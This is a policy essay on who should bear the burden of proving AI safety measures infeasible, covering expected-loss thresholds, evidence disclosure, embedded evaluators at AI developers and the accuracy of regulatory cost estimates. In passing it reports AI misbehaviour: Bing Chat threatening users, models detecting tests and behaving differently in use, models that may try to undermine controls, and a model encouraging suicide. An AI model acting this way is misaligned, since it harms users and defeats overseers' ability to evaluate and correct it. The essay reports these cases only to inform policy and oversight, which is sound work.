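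The last objection is that a strict demand for proof could amount to a ban. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, write that states should not let AI products onto the market until their potential adverse effects "are fully understood". Nobody fully understands the effects of general-purpose models, so a regulator who took this literally would have to prohibit them all. Other supporters of shifting the burden ask for less. *Affirmative safety* (2024) would require evidence that developers understand their systems and have safeguards that keep certain risks below an acceptable level. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, call for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety.

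A feasibility rule can also produce a ban by accident. If a measure is impossible but the developer cannot prove it, the model stays off the market, and a stricter standard of proof makes this more likely. The standard should therefore depend on how bad an accidental ban would be compared with excusing a developer from a measure that was feasible.

### Comparing the two mistakes

As before, *p* is the probability that the official gives to the measure being feasible. The official can make two mistakes:

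- requiring a measure that turns out to be infeasible, which causes a loss *R*
- excusing the developer from a measure that was feasible, which causes a loss *E*

*R* includes wasted engineering and whatever users lose while the model is unavailable. *E* is the harm that the measure would have prevented, minus the ordinary cost of complying. If the official requires the measure, the expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *R*. If the official excuses the developer, it is *p* × *E*. Requiring the measure is better when

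(1 − *p*) × *R* < *p* × *E*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / (*R* + *E*).

If *R* is $200 million and *E* is $2 billion, the threshold is 200 / 2,200, or about 9 percent. An official who thinks the measure has only a 30 percent chance of being feasible should still require it, because the expected loss is $140 million from requiring it and $600 million from excusing the developer.

Suppose instead that the figures are reversed, so the measure would prevent $200 million of fraud, but if it is required and proves infeasible, hospitals will lose a model they rely on, at a cost of $2 billion. The threshold rises to about 91 percent. At the same 30 percent chance of feasibility, the expected loss is $1.4 billion from requiring the measure and $60 million from excusing the developer, so the official should excuse the developer.

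The rule determines the burden and the standard of proof together:

| *E* compared with *R* | Require the measure if *p* is above | Equivalent legal rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 9% | The developer must prove infeasibility with 91% confidence |
| 3 times as large | 25% | The developer must prove infeasibility with 75% confidence |
| Equal | 50% | Preponderance of the evidence; the burden matters only in a tie |
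| One third as large | 75% | The regulator must prove feasibility with 75% confidence |
| One tenth as large | 91% | The regulator must prove feasibility with 91% confidence |

A developer that considers only its own losses will use a different threshold from society's. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. A precaution that lowers the chance of that damage from 2 percent to 1 percent saves society $2 billion on average, but it saves the developer at most $50 million, because the developer cannot lose more than it owns. If a mistaken requirement would cost the developer $200 million, its own threshold is 80 percent, while society's is 9 percent. So a developer can honestly consider a precaution not worth attempting when society would want it to try.

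A quick waiver for firms that truly cannot comply reduces *R*, and an excusal that expires after six months reduces *E*. If an official can buy a good test for much less than either loss, it is usually better to test before deciding than to guess. The developer may be the main source for the estimate of *R*. If it persuades the official that *R* is $2 billion when it is really $200 million, the threshold in the first example rises from 9 to 50 percent.

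### When people disagree about the danger

People disagree about *E* far more than about most engineering questions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) discusses a 2022 tournament in which AI experts and skilled forecasters spent months trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median forecaster at 0.38 percent. The 75th percentile estimate among the experts was at least 100 times the 25th percentile estimate among the forecasters.

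A disagreement this large can lead two officials who agree completely about the engineering to opposite conclusions. If *E* is $20 million instead of $2 billion, and *R* is still $200 million, the threshold rises from 9 to 91 percent.

One solution is to average the estimates, since the expected loss depends only on the average value of *E*. If the official gives the two estimates equal weight, the threshold is about 17 percent, close to what the pessimist wants. If the official gives the high estimate only a tenth of the weight, the threshold is about 48 percent. But averaging lets anyone lower the threshold by offering a high enough estimate of *E*.

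Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records would not expose such a person. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1 percent. Under a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scored higher. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numerical forecasts are still useful because people can check who predicts AI progress accurately. That is a good reason to record forecasts about AI, but it doesn't solve the problem for very rare disasters. But if the danger can't be estimated reliably, nobody can be confident that it is negligible.

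It can be easier to ask how large *E* would have to be to justify a requirement than to estimate *E* itself. If *R* is $200 million and the measure has an even chance of being feasible, the official should require it whenever *E* is above $200 million. People who think *E* is $500 million and people who think it is $50 billion can therefore agree to require the measure. An official can also start with measures for which *R* is small. If a mistaken requirement would cost only $2 million, the threshold is 9 percent even for the person who thinks *E* is $20 million. Such measures are often duties to test and report, which prevent less harm directly than a filter does, so *E* may be smaller for them too.

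### The argument over evidence-based policy

In September 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of certain advanced models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. He said regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. Around the same time, seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani published an article arguing that "highly committal" policies should require evidence of risk that meets a high standard.

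Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that such a standard can make evidence harder to get, because companies control much of it and don't have to release it. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Evidence of past safety can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it was destroyed on its tenth.

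Casper and colleagues also argue that demands for more evidence are a familiar way to delay regulation. They ask readers to match three quotations to the debates over tobacco, climate change and AI. The quotations sound alike, but this is weak evidence about AI. Someone who correctly dismissed a false alarm would have used the same words, and Casper and colleagues compare AI only with debates in which the danger was real.

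Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. They accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registering frontier models, commissioning outside risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. A mistaken process rule usually creates some unnecessary paperwork, so *R* is small and modest evidence is enough to require the measure. A requirement for a 99 percent filter is a substantive rule and needs stronger evidence.

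Bommasani and colleagues take a similar position in their 2025 report for Newsom, even though Bommasani also led the article that Casper and colleagues criticize. They count simulations, adversarial testing and historical comparisons as evidence, and point out that people can predict the harm from a nuclear weapon without seeing one explode. In one of their historical cases, researchers at ExxonMobil predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In another, computer scientists warned of insecure operating systems in 1976, and twelve years later a student's program infected 5 to 10 percent of the machines on the internet in a day. The weaknesses were hard to remove by the time the internet became commercial.

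These cases show that a company can have better forecasts than it admits, and that waiting for harm can make a fix more expensive. They can't show how often early warnings are right, because Bommasani and colleagues chose them for their lessons. The report also recommends that policymakers focus on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. This demanding test keeps part of the burden of proof on the regulator.

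The two sides therefore agree that developers should have to disclose more. They disagree mainly about burdensome rules against harms that nobody has observed. The law professor John McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, sees "an overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risks now, and would wait until regulators know more. Narayanan and Kapoor argue on democratic grounds that a government should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give restrictions on openly released models as an example of a burdensome policy that would need a better justification.

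Waiting makes sense only if regulators will learn something while they wait, and they may learn little if developers don't have to share what they know. But the objection to speculation is strong when a regulator wants to impose a large cost because of an extreme estimate of *E*. It is weaker against the regulator's view of *p*, because engineers can measure how many dangerous requests a filter stops, even if people never agree on the chance of extinction.

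### The argument from international law

Druzin and colleagues argue from the precautionary principle that international law already obliges states to regulate AI's threat to human life. Under the best-known version of the principle, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. They argue that the principle now extends to public health and dangerous technology.

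On one reading, the principle also reverses the burden of proof. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic required states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive waste at sea to report scientific studies showing that the dumping would not be hazardous. In 1995, when New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to reopen a case about French nuclear tests, Judge Weeramantry argued for reversing the burden because the party causing the danger may hold most of the information about it. Druzin and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI developers.

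This argument is legally weak. Weeramantry was dissenting, and in 2010 the court said that a precautionary approach does not by itself reverse the burden of proof. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal lacks enough international support. The reversal would also apply to proof of danger, not to proof that a precaution is infeasible. The words "cost-effective" give a developer some room to argue that a measure is too expensive. Still, a legislature can adopt Weeramantry's reasoning without being obliged to.

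The legal scholar Cass Sunstein criticizes the precautionary principle but accepts a narrower version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases he favors a large margin of safety, but he wants regulators to achieve it by the cheapest means. His position supports setting a low threshold for *p* when *E* may be enormous and asking the developer whether another measure would achieve the same result at lower cost.

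### How far the comparison with lead holds

The comparison with leaded gasoline is strongest on private information. GM and Ethyl had the test results and the memos about substitutes, and Bommasani and colleagues say that frontier developers know the most about their models' abilities and risks.

The comparison with leaded gasoline is weaker on research funding. Casper and colleagues report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the top 20 organizations by papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. They also cite a study finding that a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for big technology companies or received money from them. This gives the industry a lot of influence, but not the near-monopoly on research that Robert Kehoe had. Several companies with competing interests fund AI research, and outsiders can experiment on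 the released models. A university group can find a working safeguard for an openly available model and publish it, which had no equivalent for leaded gasoline.

The comparison fails in other respects. Lead was a known poison that doctors could measure in blood, whereas AI's possible harms range from fraud to biological weapons, and a safeguard against one may do nothing about another. No developer could meet a regulator's demand to respond to "the risks of AI" in general.

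AI methods also change much faster than fuel chemistry did. Tetraethyl lead was the same compound in 1985 as in 1921, but a safeguard that is impossible for this year's model may be routine for the next, and one that worked on an old model may fail on a new one. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when someone is testing them, so a model that does well in tests may behave differently in use. Conclusions about feasibility will therefore probably need to be revisited as models change.

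AI's benefits may be much larger and more varied than those of an octane additive. Ramakrishnan stresses that many of the benefits go to people other than the developer, so society can lose more than the company does when a rule keeps a useful model off the market. This raises *R*, but it isn't a reason to accept a developer's figure for it, since Ethyl's side also made large claims about fuel savings.

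AI developers themselves warn about their products. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The next month, Anthropic released a model with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that they were needed. Kehoe never gave the public such a warning about leaded gasoline. These statements make it easier for a regulator to show that a danger is credible, because the developer can't easily dismiss its own report as speculation. But a company can be candid about a danger and still exaggerate how hard it is to prevent. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be unwise to assume that AI companies are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

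### Splitting the burden

One option is to give each side the burden of proof on the question it can answer best. Because the strongest doubts about AI rules concern the danger, the regulator would first have to show a credible risk and a plausible measure. The developer, whose advantage is greatest on feasibility, would then have to prove that the measure is infeasible. If the developer succeeded, the regulator could still impose the measure, but only by answering with a forecast based on a reliable method, much as the court demanded of EPA in *International Harvester*.

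In the invented case of the 99 percent virus filter, the regulator might begin with the developer's report that the model helps novices, and with a published filter that stops 99 percent of attempts on a smaller model. The developer might answer that twelve engineers spent six months on four designs, and that the best one stopped 96 percent of attempts while refusing 8 percent of ordinary biology questions. The regulator would then need evidence beyond the small model's result. It might show that the published method had kept its performance on two successively larger models, or that verifying the identity of doctors and biologists would remove most of the wrongful refusals.

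The regulator's initial burden must be neither too heavy nor too light. Requiring proof that people had already been hurt would restore the Kehoe rule, while accepting any imaginable disaster would make the developer answer every fear that anyone could describe. A reasonable minimum might be to identify a specific way the model could cause harm, a test or incident that supports the concern, and a safety measure that has worked somewhere. Ramakrishnan proposes something similar for lawsuits. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, such as by encouraging a user's suicide, the plaintiff would not need further evidence of negligence to reach a jury. In a stronger version, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it was not negligent.

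The split doesn't settle who loses if the official is still undecided at the end. In *International Harvester*, the loser was in effect the agency, because the court thought a mistaken refusal was the worse error. By the same reasoning, the developer should lose when *E* is well above *R*. It would be better for the legislature to decide this in advance for each type of measure, because if officials had to estimate *R* and *E* in every case, both sides would spend their effort on inflating the figures.

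The third step is the weak point because the regulator needs to run its own tests, on the developer's model or a comparable one, to answer a competent showing of infeasibility. If it can't run them, it will have little with which to rebut the developer's evidence, even when that evidence is wrong.

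## Getting the evidence out of the firm that holds it

A regulator that cannot run its own tests has to judge an infeasibility claim largely from the developer's records, whoever bears the burden of proof. The law should specify which records the developer must hand over before any dispute starts. Otherwise the developer will choose what to send, and the regulator will notice a gap only if it already knows what to ask for.

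Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies do not usually state their safety arguments in a standard form that outsiders could prove right or wrong. Cotra is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, and there is no settled way to measure that risk. Infeasibility claims should be easier to standardize because each concerns one safety measure and one deadline.

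### What the developer should file

In the invented case of the 99 percent virus filter, the developer might have to file seven things.

| What to file | In the filter case | Why the regulator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact measure tested | The model version, the test questions, and the target for blocked attacks and wrongful refusals | The developer may have failed at a harder task than the one proposed |
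| The methods tried | Four filter designs, and any others that engineers considered but did not build | An obvious method may be missing |
| All results, including failures | Every test run, with the logs | A few selected runs can make a promising method look hopeless |
| Cost, item by item | Engineers, computing power and lost sales, with the assumptions behind each | Computing bills are records, but lost sales are a forecast |
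| Staff and computing power committed | Twelve engineers for six months, compared with the number who built the model | A neglected problem can look like a hard one |
| Internal assessments of alternatives | Memos comparing the filter with identity checks for biologists | Employees may be more optimistic than the company's lawyers |
| What would change the conclusion | A design that stops 99 percent of attacks and refuses under 2 percent of biology questions | The regulator knows when to reopen the question |

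The file has to contain the evidence as well as the conclusion, because a confident conclusion can rest on weak evidence. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its Opus 4.6 model could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reports in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model. A survey may be the best evidence left in that situation, but a regulator should know that the conclusion rests mainly on one.

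Internal assessments belong in the file because companies are often less certain in private than in public. Standard Oil's memo on benzol blends is an extreme example. In a milder case, Anthropic publicly reported in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. The public statement left out most of this uncertainty, though it wasn't false.

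A company can also avoid writing down what it would rather not know. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) cite research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster. They want AI developers to document decisions that trade off risks, along with the reasons. They also argue that good records can reduce a company's liability, whereas van der Merwe and colleagues expect fear of lawsuits to discourage record-keeping. Both are plausible, since records help careful companies but hurt careless ones, which will therefore keep them only if they have to. Record-keeping must start during development, as it already does for makers of aviation software, because a company that assembles a file after the regulator proposes a rule can include only the records that survived.

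### Checking the file against other people's knowledge

The regulator could put the same questions to every developer and to suppliers, as EPA did with carmakers and catalyst makers in 1972. It could ask whether the company has tried the measure, what happened, and what it cost. One rival's success would refute a developer's claim that the measure is technically infeasible. Similar failures at three rivals would support the claim, so an honest developer has reason to welcome the questions. Cloud providers could confirm how much computing power the developer had rented for its tests.

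Rivals can also mislead the regulator, since they may all prefer to avoid the requirement, or one of them may want it and understate its cost. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) suggests DuPont as a possible example. The company held patents on promising substitutes for CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and may have seen the CFC phaseout as a chance to gain market share. The regulator should therefore ask rivals for test records rather than opinions.

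An independent scientific body could read the developer's file and repeat a few of the tests, a role that the National Academy of Sciences partly played for car exhaust. Without a legal right to use the model, it could only comment on the developer's account. It would also need to work quickly, because a careful study that takes eighteen months may describe a model that the developer has already replaced.

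In the United States it is already a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency. The law deters false facts better than false judgments, because a prosecutor can check whether a company tested four designs but would struggle to prove that an executive did not believe a filter was "infeasible". That is another reason to require the seven items separately, signed by a named executive. If the penalties are very severe, though, lawyers may qualify every sentence until the file is useless.

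Employees can reveal results the company left out of the file, but whistleblower laws usually cover reports of danger or lawbreaking, and an engineer who knows that a cheap filter worked may have seen neither. Since 2016, American law has protected people who confidentially give trade secrets to the government, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A duty to file all results would help, because hiding the successful test would then be a violation. It would not help much if only five people knew about the test and the company could guess which of them had talked.

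### When the developer withholds data

In 1722 an English court heard the case of a chimney sweep's boy who had found a jewel and taken it to a goldsmith's shop. The apprentice removed the stones, and the shop did not return them. The judge told the jury to assume the stones were of the finest quality unless the goldsmith produced them. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. If a developer withholds the logs of its filter tests, an official could similarly assume that the logs show the filter working.

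The inference should be weaker the more often honest developers would also withhold the data. Suppose the official initially puts the probability that the filter is feasible at 50 percent. Suppose also that developers withhold successful test results 60 percent of the time but failed ones only 5 percent of the time, because failures support their claim. Withholding then raises the probability to 92 percent. But if fear of leaks makes developers withhold failed results 40 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 60 percent. A secure way to file data would reduce that fear, making a refusal to file stronger evidence that the filter is feasible.

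An adverse inference works only if the data exist or once existed. In American federal lawsuits, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavorable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. A developer that routinely deletes its logs after thirty days would probably avoid this presumption, unless the law required it to keep them.

An adverse inference also doesn't cover tests that nobody ran. Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox* argues that AI developers are best placed to foresee harmful behavior and currently have the least incentive to try. Rane proposes legal presumptions that developers could rebut by publishing full analyses of a model's behavior, independent tests on realistic uses, and data and code that others can verify. An official might apply the same approach to feasibility by presuming that a measure is feasible until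 the developer files a record of a competent attempt at it. This is harsher than an adverse inference because it penalizes the developer for not investigating.

### How incentives shape a cost report

A regulator can also try to give firms a financial reason to report honestly. In 1977 the economist Evan Kwerel showed that a firm's incentive to misreport its costs depends on how it expects the regulator to use the report. As Harrington and colleagues summarize the result, firms that expect a fee on pollution gain by understating the cost of cleaning up, while firms that expect tradable permits gain by overstating it. Combining a fee with permits can make accurate reporting the most profitable choice.

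Suppose an industry emits 100 tons of a pollutant. Removing the first ton costs about $1, the second $2, and so on up to $100 for the last. The harm also rises, from $1 for the first ton emitted to $100 for the hundredth. The best result is 50 tons of emissions, where removing one more ton would cost about as much as the harm it prevented. The regulator knows the harm but must ask the industry about the cost, and it sets its policy where the reported cost of removing another ton equals the harm from that ton.

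- **Fee:** If the industry is honest, it pays $50 for each ton it emits. If it reports a third of its true costs, the regulator concludes that a $25 fee will cut emissions to 25 tons. The industry pays the low fee and emits 75.
- **Permits:** If the industry is honest, the regulator sells 50 permits, which trade at $50. If it reports triple its true costs, the regulator sells 75, and they trade at only $25.
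- **Both:** The regulator sells permits and promises to buy back unused ones at the price where reported cost meets harm. Tripling the reported costs now produces 75 permits with a buyback price of $75, so nobody will sell one for less. Understating costs produces only 25 permits, and scarcity drives their price to $75. Honesty keeps the price at $50.

The industry's total bill, including cleanup and payments to the regulator, is as follows.

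| Costs the industry reports | Fee | Permits | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the true costs | $2,188 | $4,688 | $4,688 |
| The true costs | $3,750 | $3,750 | $3,750 |
| Three times the true costs | $4,688 | $2,188 | $4,688 |

The combination works only if firms have to buy their permits. If the regulator gave permits away and still bought them back, a firm could turn a $1,250 cleanup bill into a profit of about $940 by tripling the costs it reported.

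To use tradable permits for AI, a regulator would need interchangeable units, like the grams of lead that refiners traded, and a reasonable estimate of the harm each unit causes. It would also need enough developers that none could control the permit price. None of these conditions holds for safeguards against catastrophic misuse. They might come closer to holding for common, countable harms, such as fraudulent messages sent with a model's help. Even then, a permit price cannot reveal the cost of a measure that nobody knows how to build.

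A cruder version might still be useful for economic claims. A regulator could excuse a developer only if it claimed that complying would cost more than $30 million a year, and then charge it the amount claimed. A developer whose true cost was $10 million would not claim $40 million, because complying would be cheaper. One whose true cost was $50 million would probably claim just over $30 million. It would be understating its cost, but the regulator would have excused the right company. This would be a bad way to handle a virus filter, since a rich developer could pay to go without one.

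### What outside evaluators can see now

Some outsiders already work inside frontier developers. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving a six-person METR team "employee-like access", with company equipment and workspace. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what the team publishes, but according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026), it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings. Under stricter earlier terms, Anthropic could block *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or redact any part of it, though it redacted nothing.

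OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes their assignments. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and reward. Goodfire will study models' inner workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

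Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the largest published assignment, in which a team of six will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

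Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI approves Transluce's staff. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish results about such models. It can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI can request redactions, but an unredacted version goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

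Transluce states that its access is not "employee-like", although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised such access in September. MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An engineer who could embarrass OpenAI by showing that a safeguard works would probably keep quiet. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

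These assignments cover how models behave and whether safeguards catch bad behavior, not what a safety measure would cost or whether a stronger one is feasible. Some of the results may still bear on feasibility. For example, if Apollo finds that monitors reliably detect a model's plans to evade control, OpenAI could hardly claim that such monitoring is impossible.

METR's work at Anthropic came closest to gathering cost evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on training compute, staffing data and employee surveys (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*) to estimate how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Similar records could show how many engineers and how much computing power a company had given to a safeguard, so evaluators with this kind of access could check much of an infeasibility file if somebody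 assigned them to.

They would still lack authority. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close socially to Anthropic's employees, and depends on access that Anthropic can revoke. The last point matters most for infeasibility claims, because a company could end the access just when an evaluator began to doubt one. But METR has disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

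### Trade secrets and the people to read the file

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November conclusions. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, but readers could not check the reasoning.

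An infeasibility file would raise the same problem. Anthropic gives compute and training information as examples of what is commercially sensitive, and a cost claim consists largely of such information. Records of failed experiments are also valuable, since a list of four filter designs that don't work could save a rival six months. Some of the file would also be dangerous to publish, because people could use the logs of a virus filter's failures to get past it. Honest developers may therefore have good reasons to resist disclosure, which dishonest developers can also give.

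The obvious compromise is to give the regulator everything and the public a redacted version. Somebody other than the developer should then judge the redactions. METR (2026) did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, comparing the published text with the original and assessing the redactions against four criteria. The legislature should also decide in advance what the regulator may publish. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government might owe a company compensation for disclosing trade secrets it had promised to protect, but not if the law already allowed disclosure when the company submitted them.

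Secrecy weakens scrutiny even when the regulator has the full file, because rivals and academics are the people most likely to notice that a developer skipped an obvious method, and they would see only the redacted version. The regulator could show the full file to a few outside experts under confidentiality agreements, though many of the best qualified will have worked for a developer or hope to.

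Finally, the regulator needs enough staff to review the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks, and its conclusions were still highly uncertain. If five developers each filed ten infeasibility claims a year and each claim took as much work, the regulator would need nearly 30 full-time reviewers. Many claims would be simpler than METR's question, but the regulator would have to hire people whom the developers can pay far more.

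Reviewing a random fifth of the claims in full would cut the work to about six reviewers, but the penalty for a false claim would have to rise to compensate. If a developer gains $10 million from a false claim and has a one in five chance of a full review, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make lying unprofitable on average, assuming the reviewers always catch it.

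## Checking a developer's cost estimate

Even a complete and honest file contains forecasts, because nobody has yet paid for a safety measure that isn't in force. A developer who says a measure would cost too much is giving an ex ante cost, the cost predicted before a rule takes effect. Researchers have compared ex ante costs with ex post costs, the costs found afterwards, for dozens of environmental and workplace rules. None of those rules concerned AI, but the comparisons show which errors to look for.

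### Predictions by government agencies

The best-known comparison, by Harrington and colleagues, covers 25 rules: ten from EPA, eight from OSHA, four from California and three from abroad. They searched the literature and consulted more than 50 experts, and kept a rule only if an agency had predicted its cost and somebody, usually an independent researcher, had later studied its actual cost in some detail. They called a prediction accurate if the later figure was within 25 percent of it, or within the agency's own margin of error.

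| What the agency predicted | Too high | About right | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution or other harm reduced | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit (such as a ton of pollution) | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

Harrington and colleagues write that total costs were overestimated for 12 rules and underestimated for 6, but in their results table the 6 is for cost per unit. Total costs were clearly underestimated for only two rules, both small.

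EPA and OSHA were not biased in estimating cost per unit. EPA's figure was too high for three rules and too low for four, and OSHA's was too high for three and too low for two. Most of the other overestimates came from California and foreign agencies. EPA and OSHA did tend to overestimate total cost, often because a rule achieved less than they expected. For example, OSHA's consultant predicted that three steel companies would spend about $91 million to control fumes from coke ovens, but they spent $5 million to $7 million. A major reason was that they did not fully comply, so the low total does not show that the rule was cheap to follow.

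Agencies overestimated the cost of seven of the eight rules in the sample that used economic incentives, such as tradable permits and road tolls, and may have overestimated the cost of the eighth, the lead phasedown. Such rules let firms find cheaper methods than officials can foresee. But these rules made up a third of the sample and only a tiny fraction of all regulation, and Harrington and colleagues worried that they had inadvertently picked rules whose costs agencies were especially likely to overestimate.

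The usual explanation for the overestimates is that firms invent cheaper methods once they have to comply. When OSHA proposed its 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, its own technical consultant called the limit infeasible. Within a year a company was selling a process that removed much of the gas during production, and total spending came to about a quarter of the $1 billion the consultant had predicted. However, invention takes time, and researchers found substitutes for CFCs during the two years while governments negotiated and drafted the rules. An immediate ban might have cost nearly as much as first forecast.

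Other overestimates came from mistakes about conditions before the rule. A consultant's estimate for OSHA's 1972 asbestos limit was double the true cost because it assumed that workers were breathing in much more asbestos than they were. Agencies also soften rules at the last minute without revising the estimate, and some deliberately estimate the highest plausible cost because a low figure might embarrass them or fail in court. Overestimates are less likely to be corrected than underestimates, because companies complain loudly about figures that are too low and nobody has much reason to complain about figures that are too high.

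Developers can overestimate the cost of a proposed rule without meaning to exaggerate. A firm may quote the price of equipment already on the market, because it makes little sense to pay engineers to find a cheaper method for a rule that may never take effect.

### Predictions by industry

Harrington and colleagues studied only the agencies' estimates, leaving out industry's because firms may overstate costs for strategic reasons. Their results therefore do not measure how much industry exaggerates. The evidence on that question is weaker, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the answer.

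The most famous example is sulfur dioxide, which causes acid rain. Before Congress required power plants to cut their emissions in 1990, industry estimates of the cost ran as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits to emit a ton later sold for $75 in 1997 and about $150 by early 1999. The $1,500 figure was the highest of the early estimates, so the tenfold gap between it and the 1999 price overstates how wrong the forecasts were. The economist Dallas Burtraw thought it fairer to compare a forecast of $250 with an actual price of around $125. Analysts did not overestimate the total cost of the program's first phase. They predicted $450 million to $860 million a year, and two later studies put the 1995 cost at $726 million and $832 million.

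In an early study for EPA, the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett in 1980 compared forecasts of spending on pollution-control equipment with what industries reported spending in the mid-1970s. Industry's forecasts were too high in four of five cases and EPA's in three. EPA's forecasts ranged from 26 percent below reported spending to 156 percent above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. But the spending data covered whole sectors and were not broken down by rule.

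Hart Hodges, writing for the Economic Policy Institute in 1997, reported a much more lopsided result. Industry's estimates were too high for all twelve rules he examined, and more than double the later cost figure for eleven. Harrington and colleagues object that he did not account for what firms would have done without the rules, and that some of the later figures were themselves forecasts.

*Comparison of EPA and Other Estimates of Mobile Source Rule Costs* (Anderson and Sherwood, 2002) compared estimates of what car and fuel rules would cost with the price changes that followed. All the estimates tended to be too high, and EPA's were the closest. However, Anderson and Sherwood both worked for EPA, and prices can rise by more or less than costs do. Estimates for California's low-emission cars fit the same pattern. In 1994, industry predicted an extra $788 per car and the state regulator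 predicted $114. A 1998 survey found $83, but the regulator ran that survey itself.

A dispute about low-sulfur gasoline is a more useful model for checking a claim. The EPA was planning to cut the sulfur limit from 30 parts per million to 10. The oil industry's trade association publicized a consultants' estimate of 6 to 9 cents a gallon, which was the cost at the refinery where compliance would be hardest. The consultants' figures implied an average of only 1.9 cents. Another firm, working for a clean-transport group, estimated 0.8 to 1.4 cents.

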